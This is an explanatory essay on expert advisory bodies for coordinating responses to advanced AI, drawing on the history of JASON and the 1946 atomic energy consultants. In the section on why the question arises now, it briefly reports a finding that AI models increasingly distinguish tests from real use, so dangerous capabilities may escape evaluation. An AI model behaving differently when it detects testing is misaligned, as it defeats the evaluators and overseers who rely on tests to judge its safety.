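# Expert advisory bodies for coordinating responses to advanced AI

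## What expert advisory bodies do and why advanced AI raises the question

An expert advisory body is a group of people chosen for their expertise who give findings or recommendations to a government, an international organisation or a company but cannot enforce them. Governments have consulted such groups about nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, epidemics and climate change, and since 2023 about advanced AI, which means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. The groups differ in whom they advise and how openly they work. JASON, a group of American scientists who choose their own members, does much of its work in secret for defence officials, while the United Nations' scientific panel on AI reports publicly to all member states.

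The sponsor is the agency or government that pays for the work and receives it. It usually writes, or at least approves, the group's mandate, which states what the members may study, for whom and for how long. A mandate can decide much about a report before the work begins. When the British government commissioned an international report on the safety of advanced AI in 2023, the report's subject was risk alone. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) noted that many countries and companies care at least as much about the benefits.

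Independence is a group's freedom to choose its members, questions and conclusions without the consent of those it advises or assesses. A group can have one of these freedoms and lack another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had full discretion over the text of the second *International AI Safety Report*, but governments had set its broad subject at a summit in 2023, and governments and international organisations nominated the panel that commented on the drafts. Capture is a body's drift towards serving those it should assess or advise, and it can happen without bribery. A panel on AI needs data from the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and Pouget and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could affect what those companies share.

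### Neighbouring institutions

A regulator has the legal power to license a product, forbid it or fine its maker, and the maker must comply or go to court. A minister who ignores an advisory group breaks no law and may face no consequences. Staff at testing institutes run experiments on AI models and report new measurements, whereas most advisers read and weigh evidence that other people have gathered. A think tank chooses its own subjects and publishes for anyone interested, and no official has to respond. Experts on an advisory body officially speak for themselves, while delegates to a negotiating forum speak for their governments and can commit them. A delegate who privately accepts a finding may therefore still oppose it on instructions.

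Actual institutions can mix different roles. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also served as the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues. Scientists write the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but representatives of 195 governments approve them line by line in a process close to negotiation. Knowing who can change a body's text and who has to act on it is therefore more useful than going by the body's name.

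### Facts, plans and compliance

Proposals for an expert body on AI often fail to distinguish three jobs. The first is to establish shared facts about what the systems can do, what harm they could cause and how sure anyone can be about either. A structured review of these facts, written for decision-makers, is called a scientific assessment. The second is to propose a shared plan, such as a level of dangerous capability at which every developer would hold back a model. The third is to make sure the parties follow the plan, which requires verification (checking that a party does what it has promised) and some penalty for breaking the promise.

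Coordination means several governments or companies acting on a shared plan because each expects the others to do so. It requires all three jobs. Suppose two developers in rival countries would each withhold a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, provided the other did the same. If their scientists disagree about whether a given model has that ability, the promise never takes effect. If they agree about the model but have not settled what withholding means (no public release, no use inside the company, no further training), each will probably choose the definition that restricts it least. And if neither can see what the other is running in its data centres, neither can tell whether the other is keeping its word. How much checking a plan needs depends on what a party could gain by cheating.

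An advisory body can establish facts and propose a plan but cannot enforce one, though its members can work out what inspectors would have to look for. Some bodies stop well short of proposing a plan. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and Pouget and colleagues think an assessment should address the decisions officials face without telling them what to decide, since doing so would damage its scientific credibility and draw it into international politics. Pouget and colleagues also hold that shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, although it does not guarantee cooperation. The claim that it was necessary rests on three examples, and it would be weaker as a general rule if states had reached even one agreement before their scientists settled the facts. Even if the claim holds, others would still have to do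 most of the work of coordination.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An advisory group can be right and still have no influence. In the early 2000s, David Cash, William Clark and other researchers on sustainable development worked out three tests that help explain why. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces them with an imaginary case in which one scientist advises one official. The scientist may be fascinated by a question that the official has no use for, so the advice has to be salient, meaning relevant to a decision the official faces. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must decide whom to believe, and credibility becomes an issue. If another official with different interests is added, both officials will want to know whether the process was legitimate, meaning fair in who framed the problem and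 whose concerns counted.

They define credibility as whether an audience perceives information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most officials cannot check this themselves, so they rely on proxies such as the members' standing, the organisation's record and how it handled outside interests. Relevance is whether the information bears on the audience's choices, including in its timing and scale. A sound finding is not relevant if it arrives after the decision, or if it gives a global average to someone who governs a province. Legitimacy is whether an audience perceives the process as unbiased and as fair to differing values and circumstances. Since all three are perceptions, governments can judge the same document differently.

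Cash and colleagues argue that advice must meet a minimum standard on all three tests at once, with several audiences. The scientists behind the Global Biodiversity Assessment answered questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, who largely ignored the assessment. The early IPCC's legitimacy suffered when participants from developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from those countries.

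A choice that helps an advisory body on one test can hurt it on another. Involving officials in choosing the questions makes the answers more relevant, since scientists working without them may carefully answer a question nobody in government was asking. But it can also make the science look political and therefore less credible. Including scientists from poorer countries can help on several tests at once. They may supply knowledge that an assessment lacked and raise questions that matter to their own governments, which then have more reason to accept the result.

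In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that followed, the group concluded cautiously that efforts to put science to use are "more likely to be effective" when they raise credibility, relevance and legitimacy simultaneously. The caution is warranted because military secrecy and great-power rivalry played little part in the group's case studies, which covered water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. The group also could not say in advance what minimum level of each quality is needed, and had found no formula for balancing the three.

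The tests risk being circular, because whenever officials ignore a report, a critic can conclude afterwards that it must have lacked relevance or legitimacy. To explain why a report was ignored, the tests need evidence that is separate from the outcome: whether the technical findings held up, whether the report reached officials before they decided, who had a seat and who complained about not having one. With that proviso, the tests seem to apply reasonably well in other fields. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies them to health advice, under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

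### Experts who change what governments want

The three tests concern a piece of advice and its audiences, but they do not explain how experts could bring several governments to the same policy. The political scientist Peter Haas offered an explanation based on what he called epistemic communities. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. A committee with a mandate is not itself an epistemic community, although its members may all belong to one.

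In Haas's account, officials cannot easily identify their national interest when they do not understand a technical problem and their success depends on what other states do. They ask experts to explain causes and effects, then use the explanation to work out what their state should want. If the experts in several countries belong to the same network, the officials hear much the same explanation and their policies tend to converge. Some of the experts then gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the original debate. On this account, experts can coordinate states without having authority over them, by changing what each government believes its interests are.

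Haas himself acknowledged that how far states act on the experts' preferences still depends on how power is distributed among those states. In the same issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists behind the British-American economic settlement after the Second World War. Haas concluded from that study that experts' agreement took effect only in areas at some distance from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on the idea was limited to groups of scientists and to single cases. Single cases are poor evidence of how often such networks fail.

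AI only partly meets Haas's conditions. AI researchers disagree about how fast the field will progress and what would count as good evidence of a catastrophic risk, so they lack some of the shared beliefs and standards he requires. AI is also far from a marginal political issue.

Roger Pielke, who also studies science in politics, was more concerned with how experts ought to behave. In his illustration, as retold in an American Scientist review of his book, a visitor from out of town wants advice on where to eat. A "pure scientist" describes a healthy diet, a "science arbiter" answers whatever questions the visitor asks, an "issue advocate" promotes a favourite restaurant, and an "honest broker" gives information on all the restaurants in town. The most important distinction here is between the broker, who clarifies or widens the choice, and the advocate, who narrows it.

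Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, argued that scientists who present themselves as neutral while using their authority to push a policy help to turn scientific questions into political ones. He regards advocacy as a normal part of democracy, but objects to it when it is disguised. In a later series of posts on the same framework, he recommends committees for arbitration and brokering, arguing that a single expert rarely knows everything relevant and always has biases.

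Pielke's roles map fairly directly onto the jobs of an advisory body. Establishing facts is arbitration, and setting out several possible agreements is brokering. Recommending one agreement is advocacy in his sense, however carefully the members have reasoned, and they would do well to admit it. His advice is hard to apply to coordination among states, because his broker hands the options to a decision-maker, who then chooses. Twenty governments have no common decision-maker, so somebody has to single out a plan on which they can converge. One of the functions Haas lists for expert networks is picking out the points around which states can negotiate. A body that aims at coordination may therefore have to give up some neutrality, and it will probably lose credibility with those who dislike its plan.

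### Why the question arises now

Advanced AI changes within months, and a few companies hold much of the evidence about it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A full IPCC assessment, by contrast, typically takes five to seven years. Peer review is too slow for much of the important research, and the most current data on what the systems can do and how people use them are often proprietary. Pouget and colleagues observed that the British-led assessment of 2024 relied on published sources and had no way to take in company secrets or classified material. Outside testing only partly makes up for this. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did before, so a dangerous capability could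 go unnoticed before release.

Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Few ministries employ staff who could judge a developer's claims about its own model, so most depend on the developers or on outside experts. A government that acts alone may also accomplish little, since a model from one country can reach users and attackers in many others, and restraining its own companies may hand the lead to a rival. Pouget and colleagues consider AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical tension. American and Chinese officials, for example, may each discount even a sound finding because scientists from the other country helped to write it.

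## JASON: scientists who choose their own members

About twenty physicists, mostly theorists, started JASON in the winter of 1959–60, and it was still producing reports in 2026. It has worked only for the US government, so its members have never had to persuade the officials of a rival power. They have had to stay useful to the officials who pay them while remaining free to tell them that a favourite project will not work.

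After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Pentagon wanted young physicists to work on military problems. Many academics already did so in the summer through defence contractors, who earned twice as much from the work as the physicists did. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*, a few physicists at Berkeley planned to cut out the contractors by forming a company called Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Charles Townes, a physicist then at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation serving the Pentagon, persuaded them to become a department of IDA instead. Herbert York, who oversaw all defence research, approved $250,000. The founders listed the best people they knew, and about four-fifths of those they invited joined. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, took the name JASON from the Greek myth; it is not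 an acronym.

Ann Finkbeiner, a science writer who has written a history of JASON, says in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) that the group created itself. That is true of its membership, but its money and legal home came from the Pentagon. The physicist Lewis Branscomb, a member in the 1960s, recalled in Aaserud's interview *Lewis Branscomb* (1986) that the founders also wanted a new generation of academics to know the government's problems before the next national emergency, because some scientists had taken a long time to learn them in the Second World War.

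### From briefing to report

In the 1960s, the members met in Washington each spring for classified briefings on the military's problems. Palladium reports that they then decided for themselves what to study, but former members remember having less freedom. Branscomb recalled that JASON's leaders negotiated the projects with their contacts at IDA, and that the work areas were already set when everyone else arrived for the summer. Richard Blankenbecler, a theorist who joined at the start of the decade, gave a similar account in Aaserud's *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler* (1987). He said a steering committee picked suitable subjects and members chose among them, though they could also propose their own. Blankenbecler did so once or twice with the group's full backing, but gave up because he could not get the information he needed. Every member has a top-secret clearance, but this does not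 oblige agencies to share their data.

By 2011 the questions came from five to ten sponsors, all government agencies. Finkbeiner reports that a question had to be specific, useful and answerable, and that the answer had to rest on equations and arguments from first principles. Each summer, 30 to 40 scientists gathered for six weeks in La Jolla, California, to work on the questions. In Branscomb's time everyone attended the important briefings and presented work in progress to the others, and it was embarrassing to have nothing to contribute. Once, when a group needed the thermal conductivity of concrete, he got up to fetch a handbook. Before he had left the room, a theorist was already calculating it from basic physics, and the result was within 30 percent of the actual figure. Branscomb thought this was accurate enough, because wrong military claims tended to be off by a factor of a thousand,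 and the same theory would work if someone proposed a different material.

The sponsor gets a written report at the end of each study. Between half and three-quarters of the studies are classified. Sponsors paid members $850 a day in 2004, a tenth of what Finkbeiner thought they could earn from industry. The lost research time seems to have mattered more to them than the money. Some came for only four days a week or skipped a summer, and their colleagues disliked this because so much of the work is arguing at length in person.

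JASON's contract allowed a small group to serve many agencies. Until 2019 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor that manages JASON, held a five-year framework agreement with the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The agreement itself bought no research. An agency that wanted a study added a task order, in effect a small contract for that study alone, as an official explained to Aftergood (2019) in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. By 2019 the members were writing 12 to 15 reports a year at a total cost of about $7 million, or roughly half a million dollars each. An unhappy agency could stop ordering studies, but all the other agencies depended on one Pentagon office to renew the underlying agreement.

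### Who gets in, and what they will not discuss

JASON's self-appointed leaders decide whom to invite, although the group is usually described as one whose members elect members. Branscomb said that it was never a democracy. Members may stay as long as they like unless the leaders ask them to leave. When the biochemist Gerald Joyce was about to become head in 2011, he had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median length of membership. Officials change jobs more often than JASON's membership turns over, so members can sometimes remember what an agency has already tried.

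Choosing its own members protects JASON from sponsors who want friendlier advisers. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, made this point in December 2020 when it contrasted JASON with the Defense Business Board, to which the Trump administration had recently appointed political allies. But self-selection has also kept JASON's membership narrow. The founders recruited their friends, and the leaders added scientists from other fields only after some bitter argument, once the Pentagon's research agency had moved into computing and materials. In 2011 half the members were still physicists and only a tenth were women.

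In Cash and colleagues' terms, JASON has high credibility with its sponsors but little claim to legitimacy with anyone else. Its limited legitimacy matters less when the government asking for advice also makes the decision. A panel serving several governments could hardly let its members choose new ones, because governments whose scientists were left out would object, as developing countries did to the early IPCC.

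British officials tried for years to set up a JASON, with help from the American group's leaders, but failed because too few British physicists wanted to join. Palladium blames a European disdain for applied science, which is hard to reconcile with the many British physicists who had worked on radar and the atomic bomb during the war. Money probably mattered too. According to Palladium, the US Department of Defense supplied more than a fifth of the California Institute of Technology's budget in 1964, so American physicists were used to working for it. Britain later had the Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence. Finkbeiner counts it among the groups most similar to JASON, but sponsors set up these other groups and help choose their members, who usually leave after a few years.

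JASON also declines to advise on policy. A sponsor may ask whether a weapon will work, but not whether to buy it. In Pielke's scheme, that makes the members science arbiters, who answer factual questions and leave the choice to others. Branscomb, however, remembered that the members did want to influence policy, and that some did so privately, through friendships with defence officials, while the written analysis stayed technical. Two studies from the Vietnam War suggest that he was right.

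### Tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia

In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest using a nuclear weapon from time to time to keep the enemy guessing. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that other officials confirmed such talk was recurring at the Pentagon. Without a request from the Pentagon, Dyson and three other JASON members decided to work out what would happen if the United States did it.

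In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only strikes on military targets in the combat zone, saying they wanted to avoid political and moral judgments. In war games, each nuclear strike on massed troops had caused about 100 casualties. But the enemy in Vietnam moved in small groups under forest cover, and the hard part was finding them. In one exercise, the crew of an observation aircraft flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company and a missile site, and spotted none of them.

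Bridges and airfields made better targets. Nuclear blasts could also block the supply trails by knocking trees across them, but "a tree can only be blown down once", and the authors guessed that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial part of the trails in a month or two. They estimated that one nuclear weapon would be as effective against supply lines as about 12 ordinary bombing sorties, so replacing the existing air campaign would take about 3,000 weapons a year. The war games had made nuclear weapons look more effective because each game ended after a few days of intense fighting.

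Dyson and colleagues then asked what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons. American forces were concentrated in 14 bases containing about 70 target areas. A coordinated strike with a hundred ten-kiloton weapons, delivered from the base perimeters, would essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. They thought occasional attacks with a few weapons were more likely, but American casualties would still be extremely high. They concluded that using nuclear weapons first offered no decisive advantage and that the danger of retaliation heavily outweighed the benefits.

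The four men spent a total of three man-months on this work and called almost all of their conclusions tentative. They had a preferred answer before they began, so their technical style looks a little like the disguised advocacy that Pielke objects to. This did limited harm, because a reader who distrusted their motives could still check the estimates of casualties, trees and sorties.

The report's effect is uncertain. Seymour Deitchman, who spent 28 years at IDA, said in 2003 that, as far as he knew, talk of nuclear use had stopped after it (*JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, or POGO). But Levi points out in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that nobody knows how seriously officials ever considered the option. Dyson and his colleagues began by noting wide agreement, among military experts and the public, that the military gain would not justify the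 political damage. The report probably gave officials better reasons for a view that most of them already held.

Secrecy also caused problems for the authors. The report's title became known long before its contents, and some people took it to mean that JASON had helped to plan a nuclear war. Weinberg recalls in *What is JASON?* that he could not correct them until the report was declassified in 2002.

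Palladium's account of this episode contains two errors. It places the study before the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign began in March 1965, but Dyson and colleagues compared the weapons they studied with that campaign. It also links the thousands of weapons a year to a permanently radioactive barrier, but they had rejected fallout as a lasting barrier because it would endanger civilians up to 200 miles away.

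### The electronic barrier

JASON's members also studied Rolling Thunder and found that the North Vietnamese were repairing the damage as fast as American aircraft could inflict it. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, came to agree, and took an interest in building a physical barrier across the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of paths that supplied the insurgents in the South. The physicists who studied the barrier idea during the summer of 1966 thought it was pointless. One of them, Richard Garwin, listed more than 30 ways to defeat it.

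They proposed an electronic one instead. Aircraft would scatter small noisemakers on the trails and drop acoustic sensors into the trees. Anyone who stepped on a noisemaker would set off the sensors, which would signal an aircraft circling overhead. The aircraft would relay the signal to a central computer, whose operators would decide whether the noise came from enemy forces and call in an air strike. The estimated cost was up to $1 billion.

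McNamara flew by helicopter to meet the physicists on Cape Cod and then approved the plan over the doubts of his generals. The physicists had told him the system was not ready and needed more study. In use the sensors proved unreliable, and Air Force officers resented having a computer operator choose their targets. The sensors worked better at Khe Sanh, in a role nobody had designed them for. North Vietnamese troops besieged about 5,000 Marines there in early 1968, and the Marines used the sensors to predict where the attackers would assemble. One of their officers later told Congress that American casualties would have been twice as high without the sensors.

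Blankenbecler told Aaserud that the barrier's real appeal, as he understood it, was that it would give the government an excuse to stop bombing the North. His own job was to find ways through the barrier, and he regretted doing it badly, because a better critique might have ended the plan early. If he was right about its appeal, the physicists were using an engineering proposal to pursue a policy, and McNamara could not fully judge the proposal without knowing that. The plan also failed to stop the bombing. JASON's advice convinced McNamara, who copied lines from one of its reports into a memo telling President Johnson that the bombing was not working. He lost the argument, and the bombing went on until November 1968.

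Former members disagree about how much of the barrier was JASON's work. Branscomb described it as a separate project for an inner circle, which most members learned about only later. Blankenbecler remembered a division of labour with a largely Massachusetts-based group called JASON East, which he said had nothing to do with the real JASON. Protesters, who did not make these distinctions, set fire to one member's garage and painted "war criminal" on the street outside another's house, and 49 Columbia University faculty members signed a petition telling colleagues to leave either JASON or the university. Many members quietly resigned, including Blankenbecler, though he left because of the war itself.

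### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

JASON's longest line of work concerns treaties that ban nuclear tests. A government will hesitate to sign such a treaty if it cannot tell whether others are cheating, or if it fears that its own weapons will decay once it can no longer test them. To help detect cheating, JASON's early members studied how to tell an explosion's seismic signal from an earthquake's, and whether an underground cavern would muffle a test.

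American negotiators had insisted for years that a test ban must include on-site inspections, but according to JASON member Blankenbecler, nobody had tried one. He went as JASON's observer to a trial in the deserts of the American Southwest, where organisers had hidden objects for a team of inspectors to find, including a buried tank that slowly leaked short-lived radioactive gas. The team did fairly well until a helicopter crash killed a geologist and ended the exercise. Blankenbecler later sat on a panel that declared cheating impossible, but he thought his colleagues had asked the wrong question. A state that does not much mind getting caught can cheat easily, so a government learns little from a yes-or-no answer about detection.

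The fear of decay became more pressing in the 1990s. In 1995 JASON's members concluded that experts could judge the country's nuclear weapons reliable without exploding any. President Clinton's administration signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the following year, and Finkbeiner writes that the study allowed it to do so. This is the best-documented case of JASON's influence. The group did not say whether a test ban was a good idea. It removed one technical objection for a president who wanted to sign, which is a weaker form of influence than changing his mind. The Senate still voted against ratifying the treaty in 1999.

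The treaty work also gave JASON a lasting job, because a country that does not test its warheads needs somebody to keep checking them. Members have reviewed the weapons laboratories' programmes so often that Congress occasionally withholds funding for a programme until JASON has reviewed it. Finkbeiner credits one of these reviews with helping to stop the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new weapon that George W. Bush's administration wanted.

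### What JASON expected of AI

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON to explain recent advances in AI and how they might bear on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines able to do any intellectual task that a person can. JASON's resulting report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), described deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, as a tipping point for AI. The members saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and wrote that the new techniques "may impact AGI only modestly". They also wrote that the "existential threats" described by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk would seem to most computer scientists "at best uninformed".

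JASON's forecast about technique has held up poorly. The general-purpose models that governments now worry about, including those behind the programming agents that Bengio and colleagues describe, are deep neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, the method JASON expected to contribute little. Researchers still dispute whether any system amounts to AGI, and nobody has shown that the existential warnings were right. But the British government commissioned its international report on AI risks only six years after the 2017 study, which gave readers little reason to expect it.

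The members seem to have gone wrong partly because of whom they listened to. All of their briefings were unclassified, and most came from academics. To support their conclusion, they cited a separate panel of prominent AI researchers, which had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Two panels drawing on the same field can easily share the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. JASON's great advantage, its access to secret programmes, did not help with this question.

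The report's views on engineering have held up much better. JASON warned that deep learning was weak on reliability, accountability, resistance to attack and other qualities that a military user needs. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can work out from them how it will respond to every possible input. In one example JASON gave, a network identified a picture of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like noise, a person would still see a panda, but the network called it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON thought such errors might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons.

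They were less consistent about self-driving cars. In the summary they described these as "limited less by technology than by policy", but in a later chapter they wrote that performance was only then becoming acceptable in easy conditions and that they expected military versions to need at least a decade of hard work. An official who read only the summary would have come away too optimistic. The press simplified further, with ITPro titling its article *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, a claim about the future, when the scientists had reported only that there were no signs of a threat at present.

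### Claims of influence

JASON is reputed to be very influential, and its members guess that they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would never have worked. Nobody can check the figure, because JASON does not formally track what happens to its reports. Many of the reports go into classified programmes, and sponsors rarely discuss their effect in detail.

A few cases are public. Finkbeiner reports that the Pentagon's research office cancelled an electric rail gun for the army after JASON found it could not be made small enough for a tank. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department official, paid JASON $20,000 to review a proposed "hafnium bomb", which its backers said would fit the power of a small atomic bomb into a hand grenade. The members found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the programme. In both cases officials asked JASON a narrow question about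 physics and were prepared to accept a negative answer. These stories come largely from people who admire the group, and nobody has an interest in publicising the reports that officials ignored.

Blankenbecler doubted that JASON had much influence even on a famous success, McNamara's decision against deploying missile defences. The members were pleased with the decision and felt that they had led McNamara to it. Blankenbecler had worked on missile defence for years and had written a paper showing how easily an attacker could defeat a system that JASON had helped to design, but he had never followed a report once it left his hands.

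Branscomb told Aaserud that, in a ranking of the ways scientists influenced American policy, he would scarcely list JASON outside military matters and would put the President's Science Advisory Committee far above it. He thought JASON was valuable in two other ways. Air Force and Navy officers briefed the group separately, and each service learned through it what the other was doing. Many of the academics who later became prominent in arms control also first learned about weapons there. A record of which reports were accepted or rejected would not show either effect.

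### Breaks with sponsors

Finkbeiner thinks a government should want advisers independent enough to break with it. JASON has come close to such a break at least three times.

In 1989 the members reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for a swarm of satellites that would ram enemy missiles. Pentagon officials said in a public summary that the group had endorsed the idea, and announced they would triple the programme's budget to $55 billion. Several members, including the chairman, told journalists that the officials had overstated their support and that an enemy could defeat the system cheaply. According to Palladium, the source for this episode, the chairman later tried to soften his remarks, but the programme's leaders were already furious. When a sponsor controls a secret report and summarises it misleadingly, the scientists who wrote it may have to choose between staying silent and publicly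 contradicting the people who pay them.

The next quarrel was over membership. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied nearly half of JASON's money and handled its contract, told the group to admit three people of the agency's choosing. JASON's leaders replied that the three did not meet their standards, and DARPA ended the relationship in March 2002. By the Nautilus Institute's figures, JASON then had $1.5 million a year from the Department of Defense and $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies. Finkbeiner reports that JASON would have closed without a flurry of calls to senior defense officials. In June, the Pentagon office directly above DARPA gave it a new contract, and the members kept control of admissions.

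In 2019 that same office decided not to renew JASON's framework agreement, which was due to expire on 31 March. Officials had been taking bids for a new one since November. Three days before the expiry date, they cancelled the competition and offered to pay for a single study, which would have left every other agency without a way to commission one. The Pentagon said only that the decision made "economic sense". Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reports that the department did not rule out consulting the group again.

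Michael Griffin, whom Palladium calls "Griffith", headed the office. Palladium traces the decision to his clashes with JASON over missile defence in the 1980s. It also hints that officials disliked JASON's finding that noises recorded during the illnesses of American diplomats in Cuba probably came from crickets, not a Russian weapon. Either explanation could be true, but Palladium offers no direct evidence, and an official who knew the contract in detail told Aftergood that he did not know the reason.

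JASON was working on three studies for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. The NNSA wanted them finished, so on 25 April it rescued JASON with a contract. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reported that the contract would run until the end of January 2020. A week later, members of both parties and both houses of Congress wrote to the Pentagon to ask for a permanent home for JASON.

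Congress then directed the department to keep consulting JASON, including on "existential and technologically-amplified threats". Palladium reports that Griffin cut the money in defiance of this order, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that the order came afterwards, in response to the cut. The department still requested nothing for JASON in its next budget, and the House of Representatives added $3 million for overheads. Having several customers had saved the group twice, though in 2019 it also needed Congress to overrule the department that had founded it.

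### The plutonium study of 2026

JASON's most recent public dispute is over access to its reports, some of which agencies have refused to release even though they are unclassified. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture was withholding one on crop production, arguing that it was part of the government's internal deliberations, and DARPA withheld another on threats to satellites.

Each American nuclear weapon contains a plutonium core, called a pit, which radioactive decay slowly damages. The NNSA wants tens of billions of dollars to make new pits, and Congress asked JASON to review the research on how long the old ones will last. JASON finished its unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging*, in March 2026. It found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far cast no doubt on how the weapons perform now. It expected better estimates by 2030, provided the government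 funded the experiments and gave them priority.

The summary was marked for the NNSA and its contractors only, and anyone else had to apply to the NNSA's own weapons office. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the agency tried to keep the text from the public until an unredacted version came out in August. The Union, which campaigns against the new pits, presented JASON's findings as support for its view that ageing is no urgent reason to make them.

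That is a fair reading of what JASON found about the present state of the plutonium. But JASON also recommended that the NNSA establish the capability to produce pits, in case ageing causes problems later. The Union's statement omits that recommendation, and the NNSA had tried to withhold the findings that weaken its case for urgency. The public needed the whole summary to compare both positions with what the scientists had written.

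## Atomic energy: the 1946 consultants and the Pugwash conferences

In early 1946 five consultants to the State Department were writing a plan that would work only if the Soviet Union accepted it as well as the United States. Their task was harder than JASON's, since JASON only ever had to satisfy American officials. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, but it had already joined Britain and Canada in declaring that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. On 24 January the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, and the American delegate would need a plan to present there.

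### Seven weeks' work

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had appointed a committee on 7 January under Dean Acheson, his deputy. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Its mandate covered only the safeguards needed to protect the United States. At their first meeting, the members decided that they could not judge safeguards separately from a plan, and that other governments would expect the American delegate to bring one. They wanted people who could work on the plan nearly full-time, so on 23 January they appointed a board of consultants.

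The chairman, David Lilienthal, headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was the only physicist. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) describes how Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues prepared it. They studied the basic nuclear physics with help from the members who knew it, toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and spent days questioning scientists, engineers and geologists. Groves's staff gave them unlimited access to the facts they needed. They started with widely differing views and expected only to list alternatives without recommending any, but after a month they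 agreed on the essentials of a single plan. Acheson's committee saw a draft in early March and had them revise it twice before they signed the final text on 16 March.

The consultants thought that the facts had brought them together and would do the same for others who went through a similar process. This was optimistic, because all five were Americans chosen by the same committee, and they had seen secrets that no Soviet official could see. Some of their technical evidence also came from earlier panels on which Oppenheimer had sat. Their agreement showed that laymen could master the subject in a few weeks, but it was weak evidence of whether a rival government would reach the same conclusion.

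### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants first considered banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to look for them, but they unanimously gave up the idea. The main difficulty was that a country takes most of the same steps whether it wants a power station or a bomb. It could mine uranium and run reactors openly, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do with the resulting material.

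Inspectors would also have to check every stage between the mine and the weapon, because no single check was reliable enough. By one estimate, a single plant enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent foreigners prying into their factories as much as anyone else would.

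The consultants also doubted that good engineers would take a job that consisted of looking for other people's bad faith. Less capable inspectors would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants gave most weight to rivalry. If every country could build its own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to make bombs, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants still regarded inspection as vital, but they wanted to reduce what inspectors had to find.

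### An owner for the dangerous plants

Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was useful for bombs only to someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. Geologists believed that both occurred in rich deposits only under special conditions. A system that covered these two materials would therefore cover every known route to a bomb, and the consultants thought it would stay valid for a decade or two.

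The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or making weapons from them. By this definition, mining uranium was dangerous even though it is only an early step toward a bomb. Using radioactive tracers in medicine and running a small research reactor counted as safe.

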